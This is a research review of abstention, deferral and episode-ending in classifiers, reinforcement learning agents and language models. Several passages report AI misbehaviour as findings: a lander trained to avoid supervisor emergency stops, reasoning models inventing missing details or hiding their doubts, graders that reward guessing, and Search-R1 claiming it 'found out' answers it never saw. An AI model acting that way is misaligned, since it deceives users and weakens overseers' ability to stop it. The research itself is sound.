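Researchers can find out where the gains come from by keeping a jointly trained classifier but ranking the images by softmax response instead of by its learned selection score. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (Mishra, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats this 2022 test for SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers on three photo datasets. The table gives the error on answered images at 50% coverage.

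| Method and selection score | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet, learned score | 10.4% | 5.5% | 15.5% |
| SelectiveNet, softmax response | 4.2% | 4.5% | 15.4% |
| Deep Gamblers, learned score | 13.5% | 18.9% | 21.8% |
| Deep Gamblers, softmax response | 4.4% | 6.2% | 14.4% |

The learned score did worse in every column, and much worse for Deep Gamblers. Any gain from these methods therefore does not come from learning which images to reject. Mishra and colleagues attribute SelectiveNet's poor selection to overfitting. The selection head learns from the losses on training images, but networks often label nearly all of those images correctly by the end of training, which leaves the head few errors to learn from.

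The remaining explanation is that training with a reject option has a beneficial spillover, producing a better classifier. Mishra and colleagues' results at full coverage give this some support. On ImageNet-100, an ordinary network got 21.8% of images wrong, SelectiveNet 21.1% and Deep Gamblers 20.8%. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary network's error was 22.3%, against 21.7% for both joint methods. But in a second set of CIFAR-100 results in the same paper, SelectiveNet's error was 22.1% and Deep Gamblers' was 22.4%, which erases most of the gain. The spillover is probably small, and on CIFAR-100 it is hard to tell from the variation between runs. The main comparison at lower coverages also leaves out the ordinary network, so it can't show how much better a jointly trained classifier is than an ordinary one when both use the softmax response.

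Weakening the signal from hard images probably does so little damage because few training images stay hard. Once a network can fit nearly all its training data, it assigns little probability to "reject", and the loss is close to ordinary cross-entropy. If this explanation is right, the damage should be greater when a model is too small for its task or when the training problems stay difficult throughout.

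To fix SelectiveNet, Mishra and colleagues penalize any difference between its learned selection score and the softmax response. This lowered the error at 50% coverage, when selecting by the learned score, from 10.4% to 4.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 5.5% to 3.3% on ImageNet-100. Full-coverage error also fell, to 21.2% on CIFAR-100 and 20.2% on ImageNet-100. The result depends heavily on the exponent applied to the softmax response before the comparison. On CIFAR-100 at 60% coverage, the learned score's error was 6.2% with an exponent of 0.5 but 12.8% with an exponent of 2.5, worse than the 10.9% for SelectiveNet without the penalty.

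### Learning to defer to an expert

In *learning to defer*, a rejected case goes to an expert, who may be a person or a larger model. The classifier should therefore account for how likely the expert is to be right. Training the classifier and the deferral rule together is attractive because a small classifier can leave the cases that the expert handles well and use its limited capacity on the rest. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proposed a widely used loss for this joint training in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*.

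Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) found in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that this loss can damage the classifier when consulting the expert has a fixed cost, such as a fee or extra computing time. They trained a small network that could defer to a larger one on CIFAR-100, at fixed costs between 0 and 1, where 1 is the cost of an error. The small network's accuracy fell substantially as the cost rose, even though its own skill should matter more when the expert costs more to consult. Accuracy fell even on the training images, which means the network was *underfitting*, or failing to learn its training data. This is also a spillover effect, because it appears in the labels the network proposes when researchers ignore its deferrals.

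The cause is how the loss represents the penalty for deferring. It can't subtract weight from the option to defer, so it adds weight to every label, including the wrong ones. With a penalty of 0.1 and an image that the expert gets wrong, the true label has a weight of 1.1 and each of the other 99 labels has a weight of 0.1. The weights add up to 11, so the network minimizes this loss by giving the true label a probability of 10% and each wrong label about 0.9%. Without the penalty, the true label would get 100%. The true label still ranks first, and with unlimited data the network would learn to pick it, but a gap of nine percentage points is easy to lose with a limited training set. Mozannar and Sontag's original version avoids the extra weight on images that the expert gets right but keeps it on images the expert gets wrong, where the classifier's own knowledge matters most.

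Narasimhan and colleagues proposed two fixes that keep the fee out of the classifier's training. In the first, engineers train the system as if consulting were free, then estimate how likely the classifier and the expert are each to be wrong. The system defers when the classifier's chance of error is at least the expert's plus the fee, which is Chow's rule with an imperfect expert. In the second, engineers train the classifier without the fee, freeze it, and then train only the decision to defer. *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) keeps joint training but changes the loss. The new loss avoids a feature of most earlier losses that causes underfitting, and it still leads to the best decisions given enough data. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) derives deferral rules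 for finished models by comparing the kinds of data on which the model and the expert each do well.

A classifier can also do badly on deferred cases because it has specialized, as Alice did. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) points out that a classifier trained to complement a person may have a high error rate on the cases it hands over. That does no harm while the person is available, but it matters if the person is away or the developer later removes the option to defer. The paper addresses this by adding an ordinary classification loss over all the cases, much like SelectiveNet's auxiliary head, so that the classifier still learns from the deferred ones. However, the mixed loss lacks a theoretical guarantee that the original had, and engineers have to set the threshold for deferring on separate data.

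Recent work suggests that underfitting is a broader problem than the results on fixed costs implied. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) found that underfitting requires an additional condition when there is one expert, but with several experts it arises from the structure of the loss, which adds up the experts' contributions. For example, if five experts all label an image correctly and the loss gives each of them as much weight as the true label, the classifier's target for the true label is only one-sixth. This target shrinks as more experts label the image correctly, so the classifier learns less about images that are easier for the experts.

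## What do reinforcement learning agents do when they can end the episode?

A classifier decides once per image whether to withhold a label, whereas a reinforcement learning agent acts many times in an episode and can no longer gain or lose points after ending it. Unless the developer gives the exit its own score, ending the episode lowers the agent's total score if it would have gained points overall by continuing, and raises it if it would have lost them.

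### How the sign of the reward changes the choice

Suppose a robot in a maze loses 1 point per step and earns 10 points at a goal 12 steps away. Finishing scores 10 − 12 = −2 and ending the episode at once scores 0, so an agent that maximizes its score stops immediately, even if it knows the way. If the goal pays 15, finishing scores 3 and the agent should walk. With a cost of c per step, a distance of n steps, a goal worth G and an exit reward of r, walking is better when

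G − nc > r.

This comparison is similar to the threshold for a single answer, but the agent repeats it at every step and ignores the steps it has already taken. Even with the 10-point goal, a robot that starts nine steps away should finish, because it would still gain 10 − 9 = 1 point.

A positive reward for each step has the opposite effect. If the robot earns 1 point per step in an episode that can last 1,000 steps, walking to the 10-point goal and ending there scores 22, while wandering until time runs out scores 1,000. The agent now avoids both the goal and the exit, although the developer only added 2 points to the reward for each step. If every episode had the same length, this change would raise all strategies' scores equally and wouldn't affect the agent's behavior. When the agent controls the length, the change can make an agent that would have left at once stay until time runs out.

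Discounting, which multiplies rewards by a factor such as 0.99 for each step of delay, adds a smaller bias. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that when success ends the episode, discounting favors finishing sooner over finishing more reliably. With a factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 for success, a route that succeeds 90% of the time in 5 steps has a discounted value of about 0.86, compared with about 0.78 for one that succeeds 95% of the time in 20 steps.

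Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analyze AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment. AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies, after which it observes and does nothing more. They prove that, for an agent maximizing its expected reward, dying is equivalent to entering a permanent state that gives zero reward. So an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards run from 0 to 1 and some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Shifting the rewards from the first range to the second therefore reverses its behavior, unless the developer gives death an explicit reward and shifts that too.

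In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that the probability missing from AIXI's predictions could represent ignorance about what comes next just as naturally as a chance of death. Their argument doesn't change the calculation for an agent whose episodes really do end with zero reward.

Martin and colleagues also found that a version of AIXI that has to learn about its environment underestimates its risk of dying. It never observes its own death, so each risk it survives counts as evidence that the environment is safe. Ordinary training avoids this problem because the agent starts again after each episode and can learn from how the last one ended. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device by leading an agent to shut itself down once it became capable enough. But they note that such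 an agent would itself be dangerous, and that designers would have to give it a safe way to stop.

### When training gets the value of an ending wrong

Developers often unintentionally set the reward to zero after an episode ends. In adversarial imitation learning, for example, an agent learns to copy an expert by earning more reward for moves that look like the expert's. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given move came from the expert. The reward is commonly −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or log D, which is never positive. With either formula, developers usually leave the reward after the ending at zero.

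In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) show the consequence of positive rewards in a world with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. An agent could instead go back from the second state to the first and repeat the opening move before finishing. The backward move earns almost nothing, because the expert never makes it, but the agent collects the reward for the opening move twice. With their calculated values and a discount of 0.99, the expert's route earns about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06, so the agent scores higher by not copying the expert. With negative rewards, every extra step loses points, so an agent that should stay upright as long as possible does better by falling over early.

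This bias can also make a method look better than it is. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to keep hopping, and a fall ends the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that output 0.5 for every move. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score, because a constant positive reward was enough to teach it not to fall. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a pair of test tasks for this bias. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm that tends to end episodes early does badly on the +1 task and well on the −1 task.

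The fix is to also learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, so that the discriminator can estimate whether the expert would have ended it there. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks as quickly as possible. Without the fix, an agent given the positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. The fix let it learn to imitate them quickly.

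The same mistake can affect an agent whose supervisor ends the episode. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) continued training a simulated lunar lander while a supervisor could trigger an emergency stop. In one test they added no reward or penalty for these stops, so training should have left the lander's behavior unchanged. But the software recorded each stop as a true ending, with no further reward to earn. The lander learned to avoid being stopped, and its rate of successful landings collapsed. They fixed this by treating a stop as an interruption, which still ends the episode but includes in the training calculation the estimated value of the state the lander would have continued from.

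Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) had made the same distinction for time limits in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. Many algorithms estimate a state's value by adding the next reward to the estimated value of the following state, which is called bootstrapping. No state follows a true ending, so the algorithm uses the reward alone. If it treats a timeout the same way, the same state appears worthless in one episode and valuable in another, depending on when time ran out.

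In one grid experiment, two goals are worth 50 and 20 points, each move loses 1 point, staying still loses nothing, and episodes last at most three steps. An ordinary agent heads for the nearest goal even when it can't get there in time. If the limit is part of the task, the agent should be told how much time is left, and it then learns to stay still when both goals are out of reach. If the limit exists only for convenience in training, the training should keep bootstrapping when time runs out, which means counting the rewards the agent would expect if the episode continued. The agent then learns to head for the 50-point goal. In Hopper, an agent trained with this bootstrapping in episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million. *Gymnasium* (2024), a standard software interface for training such agents, reports true endings and cutoffs as separate signals.

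When an agent exits by handing its task to a person, it earns nothing more, but the person may still finish the task. This kind of exit therefore differs from both a true ending and a cutoff. The developer has to decide what the handover is worth and set the exit reward to that value, because the default of zero may be far too low, or far too high if every step loses points.

### The exploration trap

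An agent can also exit for the wrong reason even when all the rewards are correct. In the maze with the 15-point goal, an agent that knows the way scores 3. If each attempt lasts at most 12 steps, a beginner that reaches the goal on 10% of its attempts and otherwise wanders until time runs out averages 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−12) = −10.5. Exiting for 0 is much better for the beginner. Walking averages more than exiting only once the agent succeeds more than 80% of the time, but it can't reach that level without practice.

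| | Goal pays 10 | Goal pays 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for walking, 10% success | −11.0 | −10.5 |
| Score for walking, 100% success | −2 | 3 |
| Best choice for a skilled agent | Exit | Walk |

An agent that learns to prefer the exit also stops collecting the experience that could show it that the goal is worth reaching. Suppose an untrained agent picks at random among four moves and the exit. Its chance of making 12 moves without exiting is 0.8¹², or about 7%. If it then learns to prefer the exit everywhere, and training makes it act at random on 10% of steps to keep it exploring, that chance falls to 0.08¹², or about one in 15 trillion.

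This agent behaves the same as one that exits because the goal's reward is only 10. The forced-answer test, which removes the exit at test time, can't distinguish them if neither has learned the route. Researchers would have to remove the exit during further training, or start the agent close to the goal and gradually move it back, until it can walk the whole route. They would then restore the exit with the original rewards. An agent that was trapped should now walk to the goal if the reward there is 15, while an agent whose goal reward is 10 should go back to exiting, because that was the best choice all along.

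Parts of this mechanism appear in experiments. Kostrikov and colleagues describe imitation-learning agents whose rewards can be positive or negative. Early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell an agent's behavior from the expert's, the rewards are mostly negative, and the agents commonly end episodes early to avoid further penalties instead of learning to imitate the expert. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, on tasks an agent has to finish as quickly as possible, agents that reached the goal more often before training performed better after it.

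Useful actions can be hard to learn if they often end the episode. To win the game Pommerman, an agent has to clear paths and attack opponents with bombs, but it can easily blow itself up. *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example in which an agent needs eight bombs to reach its opponents and each bomb has a 40% chance of killing it. The agent would survive all eight less than 2% of the time, and it gets the reward only after every opponent is dead.

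Liu and Jing (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *When Do Options Help?*. They trained agents to cross a grid of four rooms and found that, in many positions, the agents kept choosing the first action that had happened to look good. Halfway through training, they copied each agent and made one copy act at random 10% of the time. They then tested both copies without that randomness. Among the simplest agents, the copies that had explored more reached the goal in 55.4 steps on average, compared with 306.7 for the others, and did better in all 350 pairs. Both copies in each pair shared the first half of training, so the extra exploration caused the difference. The result also shows that the original behavior was not optimal.

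None of these experiments gave an agent a voluntary exit while it could still learn a better route, so the evidence for the full trap is indirect. An exit action can even help training. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) added a "Done" action to the end of every expert demonstration and let the agent use it to end episodes. Training became significantly faster because the agent no longer spent the rest of each episode idle and could complete more episodes. The demonstrations used "Done" only after the task was complete, so they also taught the agent when to use it.

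### Skills that shrink to a single step

Some agents learn a set of skills, such as walking to a door, along with a rule for when each skill should hand back control. Researchers call these skills "options", a term unrelated to exit options. Ending a skill doesn't end the episode, because the agent immediately picks another skill or the same one again. But the agent is still learning when to stop, and it usually learns to end its skills all the time.

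Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, trained such agents on Atari games. Without a penalty for stopping, the chance of ending a skill soon rose to 100%, so each skill lasted a single step. This happened because continuing a skill can never be better than choosing freely among all the skills, since the current skill is one of the choices. Training therefore raises the chance of ending a skill whenever another looks even slightly better, and never lowers it.

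Their remedy is a *deliberation cost*, η, which the agent pays for ending a skill. Let Q be the expected score for continuing the current skill and V the expected score for choosing again. Training then lowers the chance of stopping when

Q − V + η > 0

and raises it when the sum is negative. If continuing is worth 4.99 and choosing again 5.00, an agent without the cost learns to stop. With η = 0.02, the sum is +0.01 and it learns to continue.

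In Amidar, a game played on a grid of paths, agents with this switching cost kept the same skill for long stretches and switched mostly at intersections. The effect on scores was less consistent. One version with η = 0.02 raised the Amidar score from 512 to 880 and the score in another game, Hero, from 2,625 to 20,100. A version that also counted future switching costs, with η = 0.005, scored 323 in Amidar and zero in Hero.

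It is also unclear how much the collapse harms performance. Liu and Jing forced their agents to end every skill after one step and compared them with agents that learned when to stop. As the number of skills rose from one to eight, the average number of steps to the goal fell from 963 to 123 with forced stopping and to 117 with learned stopping. In a second version of the task, agents with learned stopping took 12% to 24% fewer steps than those with forced stopping when they had two skills, but 11% to 37% more when they had eight. Constant stopping may therefore result from how the agent learns without being the main reason it performs badly.

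A fixed cost also needs careful tuning, since too high a cost keeps an agent from switching when it should. In *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026) have the agent learn the cost instead. They show that it can't do this by maximizing its score, because the cost only subtracts from the score, so the best value would always be zero. They therefore train the cost to match the current skill's lead over the best alternative. If the current skill is worth 5 and the next best 3, the cost of stopping is 2. If another skill becomes worth 6, the cost falls to zero. In a navigation task where the goal moved partway through training, these agents succeeded in 52% of the ten episodes after the move, compared with 18% for agents with a fixed cost.

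### Quitting partway through a response

A language model also ends its own episodes, because a response is complete when the model produces a special end marker (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). Longer responses leave more room to reason and correct mistakes, but some training methods subtract points for length, which acts like the penalty per step in the maze. If a right answer earns 1 point and every thousand tokens (the short pieces of text that a model writes) loses 0.1, solving a problem that takes 12,000 tokens scores −0.2, which is worse than taking an exit that scores zero.

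Agents that operate computers can have an explicit stop action. *Towards General Computer Control with Hierarchical Agents and Multi-Level Action Spaces* (2025) trains the stop action together with the rest of the agent's behavior, so that the agent can finish when the screen shows that the task succeeded. It also adds an action for waiting while a page loads.

Davidov and colleagues, whose work on quitting in the middle of a response appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, give the most complete theory for language models. They treat abstaining as one more token that the model can produce at any point. If r is the reward for abstaining, on a scale where a right answer earns 1, and V is the model's chance of ending with a right answer if it carries on as usual, their rule is to abstain as soon as

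V < r.

With exact values of V, the rule also scores at least as well as deciding from the prompt alone. But it can do worse than waiting for a fixed later point, because some responses recover. Suppose r is 0.4 and V has fallen to 0.3 after 50 tokens. By token 100, V recovers to 0.6 in half of such responses and drops to zero in the other half. Quitting at once scores 0.4. Waiting until token 100 and quitting only the half that dropped to zero scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

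Davidov and colleagues also prove that no other way of abstaining can beat the rule if the underlying model is the best possible at answering. This proof has little bearing on real models, because when answers are either right or wrong, such a model would solve every problem that has a correct answer within the length limit and would have no reason to quit any of them.

In the experiments, a small added network estimated V at each token. Without an exit, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 43% of olympiad mathematics problems right. When it quit 90% of its attempts, it got 91% of the rest right, compared with 75% for the best alternative method. That is about 9 right answers per 100 problems instead of 43, so quitting this often raises the total score only if each exit is worth more than about 0.38 of a right answer.

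When the model quit 10% of its attempts at grade-school problems, its accuracy on the rest rose from about 87% to 92%. At that rate, the rule saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as deciding from the prompt alone, because the model has to write part of a response before quitting. The same approach also worked for avoiding toxic text. When the model quit 30% of its responses, none of the rest were toxic, while the best alternative had to quit 60% for the same result.

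All of these gains are replacement effects. Davidov and colleagues did not retrain the models, so the rule only cuts off responses that the models would have written anyway. Applying the rule during training would be riskier, because V would then measure the skill of a model that is still learning. In the maze with the 15-point goal, the rule would make an agent early in training exit until it could reach the goal 80% of the time, cutting off the attempts it needed to learn to do so.

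## Does training language models to abstain make their answers more honest?

Training a model to say "I don't know" changes its weights, so unlike cutting off a response partway, it could also change the answers the model still gives. Here, a model is honest if it presents something as known only when it has grounds for it. By this definition, a *hallucination*, a plausible falsehood stated as fact, isn't honest, and neither is a lucky guess stated as fact.

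Abstention training could make a larger share of a model's answers true in two ways. The model could get more questions right, or it could just abstain on some questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly. Accuracy on answered questions rises in both cases, so researchers need to check whether the model gets more questions right overall than one that had similar training but no reason to abstain.

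### The incentive to guess

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models hallucinate partly because right-or-wrong grading favors guessing. They compare a model that always admits uncertainty with one that is otherwise the same but guesses. For example, suppose both know 60 of 100 answers, and the guesser gets 4 of the other 40 right by luck. The guesser scores 64 and the honest model 60, even though the guesser gave 36 false answers. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring model will keep the guesser.

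Every model has gaps in its knowledge where it can guess. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them one by one. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, a model should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays after pretraining. Permission to abstain may not stop this. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

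### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

If the argument is right, training that rewards only correct answers should make models abstain less. *AbstentionBench* supports this. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises, missing details or no known answer. They created some of the questions by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems, leaving only the final question.

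Two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models often invented the missing details, and sometimes gave a definite final answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. The second failure is clearly dishonest in the sense above, because the answer left out the doubt expressed in the reasoning. Giving the models more room to reason generally raised their accuracy on answerable questions and lowered abstention further. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones.

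Both reasoning models learned by imitating written-out solutions, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of grading. Tülu 3, a family of models, is a better test because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, lowered abstention. The measurements are somewhat noisy because a language model judged which responses were abstentions, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

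Newer reasoning models show much the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested open models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the versions without reasoning training were better at abstaining. The reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but continued to reason. When the researchers trained four of them with a reward that penalized reasoning past that point, abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average, and the models kept their ability to answer.

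Making an already trained model reason more, with nothing else changed, can also make it abstain less. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash without search results abstained on 45.0% of unanswerable questions with reasoning off and 6.7% with reasoning on. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports that more reasoning also lowered abstention in GPT 5.4 on 6,069 robot instructions, many of them impossible or ambiguous.

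Some of the latest models abstain often, but a high abstention rate is not enough to show that a model notices when no answer is right. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* asked eight models each of its Arctic science questions twice, once with the right answer among the choices and once with another wrong answer in its place. When the right answer was there, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained 36.1% to 48.5% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each. The small rise may partly reflect gaps in the models' knowledge of Arctic science, since a model that doesn't know the right answer can't tell that it is missing.

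These results show how often models answer when they shouldn't, but not whether abstention training makes the remaining answers truer. Testing that requires comparing the same model trained in two different ways.

### A reward that separates "I don't know" from a wrong answer

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of scoring abstentions during training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. In the ordinary version, a right answer scored +1, and a wrong answer or an abstention scored −1. The TruthRL version was the same except that an abstention scored 0.

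The training method was GRPO, which compares each response with the average for a group of responses to the same question. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the ordinary reward gives them all −1, and the model learns nothing from the question. TruthRL's reward puts the abstentions above the average, so they become more frequent. When right answers outnumber wrong ones, the average is above zero and abstaining becomes less frequent. The method therefore pushes the model toward answering when its chance of being right is above 50%, which is the threshold Chow's rule gives for these scores. In training, abstention rose on questions where the model produced no right answers and fell where it produced at least one.

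The table gives the averages over the four question sets for Llama when it also received search results.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |

TruthRL answered more questions correctly than the untrained model, but the gain probably came from practice on the questions and not from the option to abstain. The share answered correctly rose from 37.7% to 44.4%, and Wei and colleagues describe TruthRL as improving the answers as well as removing false ones. Ordinary training, however, raised that share to 52.2%. Compared with ordinary training, TruthRL gave about 29 fewer wrong answers and about 8 fewer right ones per 100 questions. The result on CRAG alone was more favorable. Wrong answers fell from 39.5% to 19.4%,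 right answers fell only from 60.3% to 56.6%, and abstention rose from almost nothing to 24.0%.

When the model had no search results and had to rely on its memory, TruthRL cut wrong answers from 53.1% before any training to 20.5%. Right answers fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%. Ordinary training raised wrong answers to 63.3%, mostly because the model guessed on questions where it had previously abstained.

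On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time and gave a false answer the other 15.5%, so its abstentions were far from random. The model trained with the ordinary reward gave false answers to nearly all of these questions. TruthRL was therefore more honest, even though it gave no more true answers.

TruthRL does seem to have improved Llama's answers to questions that ask it to compare two things, such as which is larger. Right answers rose from 49.5% before training to 68.9% after, while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so most of the errors that disappeared must have become right answers. However, this test left out the model trained with the ordinary reward, which might have improved as much or more. That model was also left out of a test on grade-school mathematics, a subject outside the training data, where right answers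 rose from 83.0% to 84.6% and wrong ones fell from 16.3% to 12.7%.

### Rewarding a model for naming what is missing

A model can learn to say "I don't know" without learning why it should. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) tried to prevent this by also rewarding the model's explanation for abstaining. They first trained Qwen2.5 3B, a small model, on about 4,600 written examples, including some abstentions that named the missing information. They then used reinforcement learning on a mix of roughly 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions.

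On an unanswerable question, abstaining earned 0.3 points, plus another 0.7 if a second model judged that the response correctly identified the problem. For instance, one question defines *x* but asks for *x*² + *y*, and the model should point out that *y* is undefined. On an answerable question, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1.

The last of these scores creates a different incentive from TruthRL's. If the model can tell that a question is answerable but doesn't know the answer, a wild guess scores better than admitting ignorance. The reward therefore trains the model to recognize defective questions, but not to be honest about the limits of its knowledge.

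On unanswerable questions, abstention rose from 9.4% to 68.1%. The model abstained and correctly explained the problem on 55.1% of them, up from 0.6%, while the much larger DeepSeek-R1 did so on 46.5%. Most of this skill seems to come from the written examples. A version with the examples but no reward for explanations still explained 50.2% of the problems correctly, compared with 8.5% for a version with the reward but no examples.

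On answerable questions, the conclusion depends on which models are compared, as it did for TruthRL. Liang and colleagues also trained a version on answerable questions only.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 32.4% | 18.8% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 32.0% | 0.5% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 22.4% | 20.4% |

Abstain-R1 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the original model, and its accuracy on answered questions rose from 60.1% to 71.9%. Training to abstain doesn't seem to explain all of this gain, because a version trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5% right. Compared with that version, Abstain-R1 gave about 10 fewer right answers and 10 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Abstaining on the same number of questions at random would have lost 13.5 right answers and removed 6.4 wrong ones,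 so the model chose which questions to skip only somewhat better than chance.

The version trained without unanswerable questions abstained on just 4.4% of them, so it would be worse for users who often ask questions with missing details, which is where almost all of Abstain-R1's benefit lies. That version's higher accuracy on answerable questions also didn't carry over to Abstain-QA, a test it had not trained on, where right answers went from 52.9% to 53.3%.

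TruthRL and Abstain-R1 provide the best evidence on whether abstention training improves the remaining answers, because each includes a version of the same model that had no incentive to abstain. In both, that version gave more right answers in total. The abstaining models' higher accuracy on the questions they answered is therefore what we would expect if training mainly removed false answers, along with some true ones. The totals don't rule out that a model also learned to answer some questions better while losing right answers on others. Checking this would take a test where the model must answer every question, which neither paper's main results include. If Llama trained with TruthRL got more than 52.2% right on such a test, abstention training would have made it better at answering.

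### Does abstaining reflect the model's own confidence?

A model that abstains honestly should abstain because it is unsure, not because a question resembles ones on which it learned to say "I don't know". Kumaran and colleagues tested this in models that had not been specially trained to abstain. They measured GPT-4o's confidence before offering it the option to abstain, so the option could not affect the measurement. To measure confidence, they took the probability the model gave to each chosen answer and rescaled it to match how often the model was right on other questions.

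Confidence was the best predictor of abstention, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its subject matter, or how easily a search could find relevant text. GPT-4o's threshold was about 77% confidence, but its behavior changed gradually, with each 10 points of extra confidence lowering the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

The experiment that altered Gemma 3 27B's internal activations tests more directly whether confidence causes the decision to abstain, which prediction alone can't show. The researchers took 50 questions the model had answered correctly, 25 on which it was confident and 25 on which it was unsure, and added or subtracted the average difference in activations between the two groups. They estimate that 67% of the effect on abstention came from a shift in confidence toward the real answers and 26% from a change in how much confidence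 the model required to answer.

This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but it is less clear that this is the model's confidence in being right. The researchers defined confident cases by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining, so the difference they added could partly represent a preference for answering. The 67% estimate has the same weakness because the measured shift in confidence includes the probability of abstaining. The experiment that stated a confidence threshold in the prompt doesn't depend on this definition. In that experiment, GPT-4o abstained more often when the threshold was higher, and the confidence recorded at the start still predicted which questions it would skip.

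Even if abstention reflects confidence, the remaining answers may not be much more accurate. When GPT-4o could abstain, it gave about 34 fewer right answers and 23 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, and its accuracy on answered questions rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. The prompt probably contributed, since it warned that some questions might have no correct answer when they all did. Raising Gemma's abstention rate from 7.0% to 66.5% increased its accuracy on answered questions only from 53.7% to 59.2%.

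One reason is that models also act on a less accurate signal, their stated confidence. The researchers separately asked each model how sure it was of the answer it had given. Its response was worse than the first measure at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it still helped predict abstention in all four models after the researchers accounted for that measure. A model can therefore be sincere about its doubts even when they are misplaced.

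Another way to make a model honest about its doubts is to have it always answer and state how likely it is to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains a model this way, with a reward of one point for a right answer minus the squared error of the stated probability. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence loses 0.81 points, and one given with 30% confidence loses 0.09. This training improved both accuracy and the match between stated confidence and results. It also avoids withholding right answers, as abstaining can, because the user sees every answer and can decide which to rely on.

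### Search agents that receive a refusal

Search tools normally return the closest passages they have, even when none contains the answer. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (*Search Engines Never Say No*, 2026) studied what agents do if the tool reports that it found nothing reliable. They tested agents on 557 questions with a search tool covering 21 million Wikipedia passages, once with the relevant passages in place and once after deleting them. An agent that honestly relied on its search should abstain in the second case.

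Search-R1, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to search and answer, abstained on less than 1% of the questions after a refusal. Its training had rewarded only answers that matched the expected one. It searched more often and then answered anyway, and over 90% of its answers were wrong. In 72% of those wrong runs, its reasoning described a finding it had never seen. For example, after four refusals in a row, it wrote that it had "found out" the answer. This is worse than an ordinary wrong guess because a user who read the reasoning would believe the answer had a source.

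The result fits the argument about grading but doesn't prove it. The study had no version of Search-R1 trained with credit for abstaining, and the other agents differ from Search-R1 in size, prompt and training.

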